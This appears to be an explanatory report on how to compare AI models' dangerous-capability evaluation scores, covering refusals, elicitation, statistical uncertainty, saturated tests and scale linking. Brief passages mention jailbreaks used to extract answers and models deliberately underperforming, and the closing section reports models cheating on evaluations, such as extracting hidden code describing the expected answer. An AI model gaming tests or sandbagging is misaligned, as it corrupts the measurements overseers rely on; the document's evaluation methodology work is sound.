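Suppose model A answers 40 of 100 questions, gets 36 right and refuses the other 60. Model B answers all 100 and gets 70 right.

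| Rule | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals count as failures | 36/100 = 36% | 70% | B, by 34 points |
| Evaluators drop refused questions | 36/40 = 90% | 70% | A, by 20 points |
| Lowest and highest possible | 36% to 96% | 70% | Unknown |

If model A had answered every question, it would have scored between 36% and 96%, depending on how many of the 60 refused questions it got right. Model B's 70% falls inside that range, so the test can't show which model is more capable. To match model B, model A would have needed to get 34 of the 60 right, or 57%. It may well have managed this, since it got 90% of the other questions right, but the refused questions may be harder.

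Evaluators could compare the two models only on the 40 questions both answered. This is fair to both models, but it leaves out the refused questions, which are often more hazardous.

*ABC-Bench* shows how much the rule matters. The table below gives approximate results for six of the eight models on its Fragment Design task. SecureBio published the refusal rates and the scores without refusals, and the last two columns are calculated from those.

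| Model | Refused | Score without refusals | Refusals count as zero | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1% | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first of these six models when SecureBio excludes refusals and fifth when refusals count as zero. It answered only 42% of the samples and scored perfectly on those. Had it answered all of them, its score could have been anywhere from 0.42 to 1.00, so it could be the best of the six or one of the worst.

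Even with full marks on every refused sample, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would score only 0.85, less than the 0.96 of the older Claude Sonnet 4. Refusals alone therefore can't explain why the newer model did worse.

On the Screening Evasion task, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every sample, although SecureBio had worded the prompt to hide the task's harmful purpose. Claude Opus 4 refused 90%, and SecureBio published no score for any of the four. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest published score, 0.78, but this ranks it only among the models that answered. A zero for these four models would not be a valid measure of their ability, because they could have scored anywhere, or almost anywhere, from 0 to 1 if they had answered every sample.

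Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a refusal. SecureBio counted cases where the company's interface blocked the request, and cases where an agent cited safety concerns and submitted only part of an answer or nothing at all. It used a language model to find these refusals by agents in the transcripts. This count excludes cases where a model deliberately gives a poor answer without mentioning safety, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as another possible cause of low scores.

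Evaluators can sometimes overcome a refusal by repeating the task a few times, as AISI did when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused its cyber tasks. If that fails, they can ask the developer for a version that refuses less. If they can't get one, they should publish the share of questions refused, the score on the rest and the range of possible overall scores.

### Identical settings or the best for each model

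Evaluators can give every model the same instructions, tools and budget, or they can search for the combination that produces each model's best performance, a process called elicitation.

Testing models under identical settings shows how they compare for someone who uses the same method with all of them. Other evaluators can easily repeat the test, and no model benefits from extra effort by the evaluator. But a shared prompt can suit some models better than others. SecureBio's early prompts for *ABC-Bench* contained more hints about biology and methods, which raised the scores of earlier models. Later models did better with a simpler prompt and fewer hints about method, so using either prompt for every model would have favoured one generation over the other.

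Even a prompt that contains no useful facts can change scores. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asked only for an explanation, a final answer and a level of confidence. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. On one of these tests, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 98.7%. A loss of that size would have put GLM-5.2 at roughly 88% to 93%, clearly behind GPT-5.5 if GPT-5.5's score had stayed the same.

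Testing each model at its best comes closer to measuring what a determined attacker could get from it. But the result depends on how hard the evaluators try and how well they know the model, and a developer usually knows its own model best. AISI thinks it probably slightly underestimated the open-weight models in its cyber comparison because it did not look for ways to improve their performance.

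Evaluators can make this kind of test fairer by spending equal effort on every model, such as three days of work and ten candidate prompts. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching the effort to what the relevant attackers could realistically do. Evaluators should choose the best prompt on practice questions and then use it on the scored ones, because a prompt chosen for its result on the scored questions may have done well partly by luck. If ten prompts each have a true success rate of 50%, and their results on 100 questions vary independently, the best will typically score about 58%.

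The two approaches can give opposite rankings, as in this invented example.

| | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical settings | 52% | 44% | A, by 8 points |
| Best elicitation, with equal effort | 55% | 61% | B, by 6 points |

Someone who saw only the first row would worry more about model A and miss that model B gains 17 points from a few days' work, which an attacker might do. The second row alone doesn't show that model A gives more help to a user who makes no special effort. Publishing both results is safest. If they rank the models the same way, readers can be more confident that the ranking doesn't depend on the evaluators' prompts. If they don't, readers can use the threat model to decide which result matters more.

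### Access to versions without safeguards

A developer can test its own model without safeguards, but outsiders often have access only to the public version. They may therefore compare the public version's score with a developer's result from a version that rarely refuses.

Suppose one company reports that its model scores 65% without safeguards. A university then tests a rival's public model, which answers 70 of 100 questions and gets 45 right. Depending on how many of the other 30 it could have answered correctly, the rival model's true ability is between 45% and 75%, so the university can't tell which model is more capable. Asking more questions of the same kind would not solve this.

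The same problem can arise within a single study. In its gpt-oss study, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of o3, without the usual refusals, but had no such versions of its competitors' models. When those models refused questions on the test of long written answers, the researchers used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get replies. A jailbroken answer may be worse than what the model could produce without refusals, so the scores are not quite equivalent.

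The best solution is for developers to give trusted outsiders a low-refusal version of their models under secure conditions. If a company won't do this, it could run the outsiders' test itself on that version and let them inspect the transcripts, though they would have to trust the company to follow their instructions. At a minimum, everyone can also test the public versions to compare, like for like, what ordinary users could get on that date.

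Training a model to stop refusing could also damage its abilities, so evaluators need to check the low-refusal version for such damage. Wallace and colleagues found that their anti-refusal training of gpt-oss did not lower its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Evaluators can run a harmless test of this kind on both the original and low-refusal versions. If the low-refusal version does clearly worse, its score for dangerous capabilities is probably too low.

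Some organisations independently compare the safeguards themselves, but GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to do so. It also notes that a company may offer the same model with different safeguards to different users.

### The conditions of a government comparison

CAISI was unusually open about the conditions under which it assessed GLM-5.2. It compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on tests of cyber capability, software, science and mathematics.

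| Condition | CAISI's choice |
|---|---|
| Access | Cloud services for the American models, and its own servers for the Chinese ones |
| Copy of GLM-5.2 | A compressed 8-bit version, which Z.ai itself appears to offer users |
| Safeguards | External filters off for the American models, trained refusals active in every model |
| Settings for GLM-5.2 | Z.ai's recommendations, with maximum reasoning |
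| Agent software | The same basic agent for most agent tasks, and an adapted version for ExploitBench |
| Budget | 1 million weighted tokens on two tests, 500,000 on another, and 300 messages per task on ExploitBench |

Compression can make a model less accurate, so CAISI first reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests. This check could also reveal mistakes in the set-up, which would otherwise look like weaknesses in the model.

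The weighted budget takes account of the fact that an agent rereads much of the same text at every step:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × (new input) + 0.02 × (total input)

Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens, reads 500,000 tokens of new material and processes 20 million tokens of input in total, most of them repeated. Its weighted use is 100,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 615,000, which fits within the larger budget but exceeds the smaller one. An unweighted limit of 1 million tokens would have stopped the agent much earlier, mainly because it kept rereading its own notes.

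CAISI used largely the same agent software and budgets for every model, but took the settings for GLM-5.2 from its developer. No model had external filters in the capability tests. However, some developers may have trained their models to refuse more than others, and CAISI did not remove those refusals. The scores may therefore understate what an attacker could do with GLM-5.2 after removing its refusals.

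GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall cyber capability to be similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months old by then.

AISI will soon have to make similar choices for Zero Energy. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI plans to test other companies' models on the network. But Help Net Security notes that a faulty router setting let OpenAI's models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. If AISI corrects the fault, the other models will face a harder test than OpenAI's did. If it leaves the fault, the comparison will be fair but the test will be easier than AISI intended. It could also correct the fault and rerun OpenAI's models. Based on the median cost of a successful run, this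 would cost $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 per run for GPT-6 Astra.

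## Deciding whether a difference between two scores is real

Even when evaluators test every model the same way, luck affects the scores. A model may happen to answer the questions in one test correctly but miss equally hard ones that the writers could have used instead. It may also solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Evaluators have to work out how large a difference luck could produce before they say that one model is more capable than another.

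### The standard error of a score

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if evaluators repeated the test with new questions of the same kind. If a model can only pass or fail each question, it is:

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of questions the model gets right and n is the number of independent questions. The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an approximate 95% confidence interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing the standard error and the number of questions with every score.

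ExploitBench has 41 vulnerabilities. If each counts as one pass or fail, GLM-5.2's score of 24% has a standard error of 6.7 points and Kimi K3's 32% has a standard error of 7.3. The standard error of the difference is √(6.7² + 7.3²), or 9.9 points, so the 95% interval for Kimi K3's 8-point lead runs from about −11 to +27. Partial credit or repeated attempts would narrow the interval, but an 8-point gap on a test this small is weak evidence of a real difference. The unexplained change in GLM-5.2's score, from 21.4% to 24%, could easily be due to chance.

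Giving the model several attempts at each question makes its score more precise, but only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Four attempts per question halve the variance (the square of the standard error), but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the variance due to the choice of questions remains.

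NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is usually more relevant to dangerous capabilities, since an attacker's questions won't be the ones in the test.

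The standard error also leaves out differences in how organisations run a test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed public results for 5,816 models. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

### Comparing answers to the same questions

Evaluators can measure the difference between two models' scores much more precisely by giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers one by one.

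| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 80 | 10 |
| A wrong | 26 | 84 |

Model A scores 45% and model B scores 53% on the same questions. If evaluators ignore the fact that the questions were the same, the standard error of the 8-point difference is 5.0 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to +18, so the models might be equally capable.

The paired calculation uses the 36 questions on which only one model was right:

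SE of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

With b = 26, c = 10 and n = 200, this gives 2.9 points. The interval is now +2 to +14, which excludes zero. Pairing helps because a hard or easy set of questions shifts both scores in the same direction, so much of the luck in choosing questions cancels out. Without pairing, evaluators would need nearly three times as many questions for the same precision.

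The same reasoning shows how many questions a test needs. Power is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level:

n = 7.85 × v / d²

Here v is the variance of the question-by-question differences (about 0.17 in the example) and d is the difference to detect. Detecting an 8-point difference takes about 210 questions, and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,500. With the same v, the virology test VCT, which has 322 questions, could reliably detect differences as small as about 6.5 points.

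In his example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, but the correct number is about 727. He assumes that the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. Under those assumptions, pairing halves the variance of the difference, but he cuts it by only a third.

Outsiders can do the paired calculation only if they have both models' results for each question. A developer could publish, by question number, whether its model answered correctly, without revealing any hazardous text.

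The more models evaluators compare, the more differences they can expect to find by chance. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, so even if all were equally capable, about four pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level. Evaluators can choose the important comparisons in advance or require stronger evidence for each one. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that corrects for multiple comparisons and runs paired tests.

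### Ten runs at a simulated network attack

The formula for the standard error is unreliable when there are very few results. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, p and the standard error are both zero, as though the model could never succeed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations that the usual 95% intervals were too narrow even with 100 questions, containing the true score 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which extends from 0 to 28% for 0 successes in 10 attempts.

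UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, The Last Ones, is an example of a test with few runs. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The Wilson intervals are 31% to 83% for Mythos Preview and 11% to 60% for GPT-5.5.

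Fisher's exact test suits counts this small. Nine of the 20 runs succeeded. If the models were equally capable, chance alone would split those nine successes at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). Researchers usually want this figure to be below 5%, so the runs don't establish which model is more capable.

Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too cautious for small samples and prefer a Bayesian calculation. Assuming beforehand that every success rate is equally likely, the same results give about a 90% probability that the Mythos checkpoint is better. Someone could reasonably use that to decide which model to investigate first, but it is weak support for a published ranking.

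Ten runs per model were unlikely to settle the question. If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, Fisher's test would detect the difference only about 12% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, evaluators would need about 42 runs per model by the standard formula, or nearly 50 with Fisher's test. AISI estimated that a long run with Claude Opus 4.5 costs $85. At that price, 42 runs on each of two models would cost about $7,000, though newer models may cost more.

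The larger the difference between two scores, the fewer runs it takes to show that it is real. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten runs. Comparing this with the closed model that succeeded seven times gives p ≈ 0.02, but comparing it with the one that succeeded six times gives p = 0.057, so a single run can determine whether a difference is significant at the 5% level.

#### What the partial steps add

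If AISI counted only completed attacks, a run that stops at step 30 would score the same as one that stops at step 3, so it also records how many steps each run completes. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, an earlier Mythos checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. The Mythos checkpoint completed the whole attack in three of its ten runs, and Opus 4.6 never completed it.

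The Mythos checkpoint completed roughly 220 steps over ten runs. Its three complete runs account for 96 of those steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly better than Opus 4.6. Most of Mythos's lead over Opus 4.6 came from a few runs in which it got past the obstacles that stopped it in the others.

Ten runs of 32 steps count as ten observations, because a model that gets stuck at one step usually can't attempt the next. The precision depends on how much the runs vary. If the number of completed steps had a standard deviation of 8 for both models, the interval for the 6-step difference would be about −1.5 to +13.5. With a standard deviation of 5, it would be about +1.3 to +10.7, which would support a ranking. The shaded bands in AISI's chart can't replace this calculation because they show the range from the lowest run to the highest, which tends to widen as evaluators add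 runs.

The steps also differ in difficulty. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a score based on nine milestones, each covering several steps. This score gives less weight to a long series of easy steps, but it still measures progress through a single network. Even a thousand runs on The Last Ones would not show how the models compare on other networks.

### When a thousand questions count as forty

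A test built from red-team findings may contain many variants of each, and a model that can answer one variant can probably answer the others. The design effect measures how much information is lost compared with independent questions:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of variants per original and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Suppose a language model turns 20 red-team findings into 1,000 questions, 50 for each finding, and ρ is 0.5.

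| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Design effect | 1 + 49 × 0.5 | 25.5 |
| Effective number of questions | 1,000 / 25.5 | about 39 |
| Standard error at 50%, ignoring the groups | √(0.25 / 1,000) | 1.6 points |
| Standard error at 50%, allowing for them | 1.6 × √25.5 | 8 points |

Writing more variants would barely help, because the effective number of questions cannot exceed 20 / 0.5 = 40, and ten variants of each finding would already be equivalent to about 36 independent questions. If the evaluators instead used 100 findings with ten variants each, they would still have 1,000 questions, but these would be equivalent to about 180 independent ones, and the standard error would fall to 3.7 points.

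Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested such predictions on real results. On a set of mathematics problems generated from templates, ρ was about 0.74. Scores on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when all 100 came from just ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. On a software test whose tasks came from 12 code repositories, ρ was only about 0.04, so evaluators shouldn't assume a value for ρ.

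They can estimate ρ from earlier results on the same test, or from a pilot with several variants of at least 15 originals. Widening the interval by the square root of the design effect worked well for average success rates. It worked much worse when the score was the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where the intervals contained the true score as little as 76% of the time. This matters for dangerous-capability tests that assume an attacker can keep trying.

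Evaluators comparing two models should apply the correction for correlated variants to the differences between the models' scores on each variant. When a group of variants is hard for both models, each model's scores are highly correlated within the group, but the differences may be only weakly correlated. The correction can then be much smaller than the one for a single model's score.

### Uncertain graders and human baselines

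An AI judge's mistakes add uncertainty that more answers can't remove. If experts re-mark a random sample, evaluators can estimate the average mistake and correct the score:

corrected score = judge's score on all answers + average of (expert's mark − judge's mark) on the sample

Suppose a judge passes 50% of 1,000 answers, and experts re-mark 100 of them. The experts fail 12 that the judge passed and pass 4 that it failed, so the correction is −8 points and the corrected score is 42%. The standard error is 1.6 points for the judge's score and 3.9 for the correction, or about 4.2 combined. The corrected score is therefore about as precise as a score from 136 answers marked by experts.

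*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends reporting this effective sample size, the judge's exact version and prompt, and how evaluators chose the answers for experts to mark. In a comparison, experts should mark a sample of each model's answers. If the judge overrates both models equally, its errors mostly cancel out, but a bias toward one model's style would look like a difference in ability.

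A comparison with people also has to include the uncertainty in the human score. Suppose a model scores 45% with a standard error of 3.5 points, and a dozen experts average 30% with a standard error of 8. The standard error of the 15-point difference is √(3.5² + 8²), or 8.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +32. Testing the model on ten times as many questions would reduce the standard error of the difference only to about 8.1 if the experts' score stayed as uncertain. The uncertainty in the experts' score doesn't affect a comparison between two models, because the same score applies to both.

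### What current guidance covers

Official guidance is recent and partly unfinished. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026. Under the draft, evaluators should report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid generalising beyond what a test covers, according to the trade news site Executive Gov. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out the interpretation of results, red-team testing and evaluations of AI agents, which together make up much of the work on dangerous capabilities.

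Some dangerous-capability tests already use these methods. AISI estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete with 80% reliability. It measured the uncertainty by resampling both the tasks and the runs 1,000 times, which accounts for luck in the choice of tasks as well as in the runs. The test had only six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more, so the estimates for the strongest models are very uncertain.

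*ABC-Bench* gives 95% intervals based on resampling ten runs per model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored perfectly on every run of the robot task, and resampling ten identical scores produces no spread. If each run were scored as pass or fail, the 95% Wilson interval for ten passes in ten runs would be 72% to 100%.

### Showing that two models are about equal

Developers often want to show that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because the test may have been too small to detect one. For example, the interval for the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones runs from about −12 to +60 points. The interval includes zero, so the test doesn't establish which model ranks higher, but the difference could still be very large.

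Accepting "no significant difference" as evidence of safety would also reward weak testing, because a developer could improve its chance of passing by testing the model on fewer questions.

Evaluators can avoid this by choosing a margin in advance, meaning the largest increase that they would treat as unimportant. The new model passes only if the upper limit for the increase is below the margin:

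upper limit = measured increase + 1.645 × SE

With a margin of 5 points, three invented tests give these results.

| Questions | Measured increase | SE | Upper limit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 1 point | 5 points | 9.2 points | Too uncertain to pass |
| 450 | 1 point | 2 points | 4.3 points | Passes |
| 1,800 | 3 points | 1 point | 4.6 points | Passes, although the increase is statistically significant |

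The developer now has a reason to run a larger test. If the two models are in fact equal and disagree on 18% of questions, the test needs about 445 independent questions for an 80% chance of passing. With a 2-point margin, it would need about 2,800. To claim that two models are equally capable, evaluators also have to check the lower limit, since the new model might be much weaker.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to changes in models' behaviour, using paired questions and margins fixed in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model. Any difference between them must be noise, so evaluators can use this comparison to check the whole procedure before applying it to two different models.

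Evaluators need a threat model to set the margin, because statistics can't determine whether 5 extra points would give an attacker much more help. They have to set it before they see the scores, because afterwards they could pick a margin just wide enough for the model to pass. Small increases can still add up over several releases even if each one falls within a sensible margin, so evaluators should apply the margin when comparing a new model with a fixed reference model as well as with the previous release.

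## Keeping the comparison valid as models change

A comparison with a fixed reference model is valid only while the test measures the same thing it did when the reference model took it. This rarely lasts, because models improve until nearly all of them pass. Models can also have the questions in their training data, find ways to cheat, or recognize that they are being tested. Evaluators then write a new test, and a score on it doesn't mean the same as a score on the old one.

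### When every model passes

In July 2026, CAISI published an ExploitBench score of 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. Two months later, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra listed a score of 100%. OpenAI and CAISI may have used different settings, but the test is now saturated, because later models can at best tie that score, however much more capable they are.

A test loses most of its power to distinguish between models well before any model scores 100%. A model that improves from 95% to 97% has raised its odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.7, from 19 to 1 to about 32 to 1. The same improvement in odds would take a model from 50% to 63%. On a test of 200 questions, luck could easily produce the 2-point gain but would seldom produce the 13-point one.

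Evaluators can often tell when a test is nearing saturation. The top scores cluster within their margins of error, and the ranking changes when the test is repeated. Most questions barely separate stronger models from weaker ones, so their discrimination measure, D, is near zero. When experts review the questions that strong models still get wrong, they find that many have doubtful answer keys.

Most public biology tests had reached this point by mid-2025. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written soon after the release of Claude Opus 4, reviewed what eight companies had published about their biological risk tests. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. As far as Epoch AI knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing on the subject.

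The three most common public tests were VCT, LAB-Bench and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Epoch AI judged LAB-Bench and WMDP largely saturated. It also found that outsiders rarely knew how one company's model would score on another company's private tests. As a result, most of the tests that allowed a comparison between developers were no longer useful for distinguishing their models.

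Epoch AI treats a low score as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score as very ambiguous, because the tests cover only some of what an attacker would need. A model that can't find a mistake in a laboratory protocol is unlikely to guide a novice through such a protocol. Even if it can find the mistake, the novice still needs equipment, materials and practical skill. The written tasks may also be unrealistic. One section of LAB-Bench uses published protocols with errors inserted, although a real attacker could look up the correct versions.

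As long as experts outscored the models, a developer could argue that its model knew less than the people an attacker might consult. Once a model outscores every expert, the developer can no longer argue this, and there is no human score to compare higher results with. A model that could help a novice do great harm would be expected to score this high, but so would one that is merely good at exams. Epoch AI found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but it thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because nobody could rule out the risk.

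A model can beat the experts on a benchmark without saturating it. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 called VCT saturated because the model had passed the expert score. Epoch AI thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8% and faulty questions were unlikely to account for all the rest. Reflection's 2026 comparison, where the best model scored 56.4% on the text questions, supports this. VCT could still rank models, even though it could no longer show that they knew less than virologists.

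Tests can become outdated very quickly. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* notes that LAB-Bench came out in July 2024 and that by September OpenAI's o1-preview was correcting laboratory instructions with 75% accuracy, close to the experts' 79%. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that companies had implicitly relied on low scores to justify their releases. Without low scores, they have to show that their safeguards would stop a capable model from causing harm, which Chan thought the field was not at all ready to do.

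Before writing harder questions, evaluators can get more use out of an old test by switching to a stricter answer format, as SecureBio did with VCT, or by measuring something other than the pass rate. On the Zero Energy network, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra differed only in speed and cost. Evaluators can still use time and cost to rank models, but these measures can't make the test reassuring again.

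Irregular, an AI security company, has taken a more radical approach with its cyber test FrontierCyber. It has models attack real phones, databases and networks without planting any bugs, so nobody knows in advance whether a model can break into a given target (Help Net Security, *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key*, 2026). Models can improve a great deal before they reach the top score on such a test. But Irregular has to predict how hard each target is, based on factors such as its defences and how many people have already examined it, and then check the prediction against what the models achieve. Because a prediction may be wrong, Irregular judges a model on the whole set of targets rather than on any single one.

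### Linking a new test to an old one

A model that scores 70% on an old test and 40% on its harder replacement hasn't become less capable. To compare the two results, evaluators can borrow a method from educational testing called the Rasch model, which puts test-takers and questions on one scale. The chance of a correct answer depends only on ability minus difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and 88% if it is two units higher.

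Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave these chances unchanged, so the zero on the scale is arbitrary. Evaluators often put it at the average difficulty of the questions. Zero then marks a higher difficulty on a harder test, so the same model gets a lower ability figure.

Anchor items, the questions that evaluators keep in both versions, show how far the zero point has moved. This invented example has three anchor items.

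| Anchor | Difficulty, old scale | Difficulty, new scale | Shift | New difficulty if B leaks | Shift if B leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −1.1 | 0.6 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −1.9 | 2.1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 1.1 |

The anchors' average difficulty is 0.2 on the old scale and −0.4 on the new one, because the new scale includes harder questions. Evaluators add the difference, 0.6, to every ability on the new scale. A new model with an ability of 1.0 therefore gets 1.6 on the old scale. If an older reference model had 1.2, the new model leads by 0.4.

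Now suppose that anchor B leaks and the newer models learn its answer. Its apparent difficulty falls from −0.4 to −1.9, and the average shift becomes 1.1. The evaluators then overstate the new model's ability by 0.5, putting its lead over the reference model at 0.9 instead of 0.4. On a question that the reference model gets right half the time, they would expect the new model to be right 71% of the time instead of the correct 60%. The mistake raises all the new models by the same amount, so evaluators can't detect it from the models' ranking among themselves, which doesn't change.

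Evaluators can catch a single leak by comparing the individual shifts, since 2.1 stands out beside two shifts of 0.6. They can drop that anchor or use the median shift, which is still 0.6. Using more anchors also helps. With 20, the same leak would move the average shift by less than 0.1.

If all the anchors leak together, none of them stands out. Unlike school examiners, AI evaluators can still check for a leak by giving the new test to an exact copy of an open-weight model from before the leak. The copy can't have learned the answers from the leak or from taking the earlier test, and its ability hasn't changed. If its linked score is 0.5 higher than its original score, the anchors are probably the cause.

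The method also assumes that the same questions are hard for every model. This assumption may fail when developers train their models on different things, so evaluators should calculate the shift separately for each developer's models and check whether the results agree. The anchors have to cover the same range of skills as the rest of the test. Evaluators must also do the linking while models still get some anchors wrong, because an anchor that every new model passes has no measurable difficulty on the new scale.

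### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is a well-documented example of a scale under revision, although it measures software work and METR did not derive it from red teaming. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR used human working time to put three sets of tasks on one scale. In the version METR (2026) used in March 2026, the tasks take people from one second to more than 20 hours.

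METR fits a curve to each model's results:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. Apart from β, this is the Rasch formula, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. Because the difficulties are based on how long people take, a two-hour task should represent the same difficulty in every version of the test, and METR can add new tasks without any anchor items.

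Task lengths are approximate. METR estimates that 80% of individual completion times are within a factor of 3 of the task's true length. For tasks that nobody completed, researchers guess the length, and 80% of their guesses are within a factor of 4.

The time a task takes humans also doesn't translate evenly into difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model with twice another's horizon may have a small lead or a large one, depending on where the two models fall on the scale.

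#### Two revisions in three months

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 by adding 73 tasks and removing 15. It re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new version. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, but the trend looked slightly different. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, keeps the two versions separate, so readers can avoid comparing figures across them.

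In March, METR corrected its statistics by removing an extra term that had made every curve slightly too shallow and so raised the horizons of the strongest models. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the change for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours to 12.0. Someone still using the old figure would have thought a new model with a corrected horizon of 14.5 hours was no better than Opus 4.6, when its horizon was actually 21% longer.

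These choices affect the strongest models most because those models are near the end of the scale. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon *fell* from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better. The original curve was shallow because it had to fit a few failures on very easy tasks, and a shallow curve extends further into the long tasks, where there is little evidence to constrain it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the uncertainty in Opus 4.6's horizon as 5 to 66 hours. To narrow this range, METR needed more tasks that the model would fail.

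#### How to count cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy to raise the score. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The model's horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted these runs. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. According to Metavert, the horizons METR measures have doubled about every 129 days since 2023. At that pace, models would need more than a year and a half to improve that much.

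Evaluators can't apply one standard deduction for cheating, because models cheat at very different rates. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan measured how often models exploit loopholes in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. METR says the prompts in the agent software can also influence the rate.

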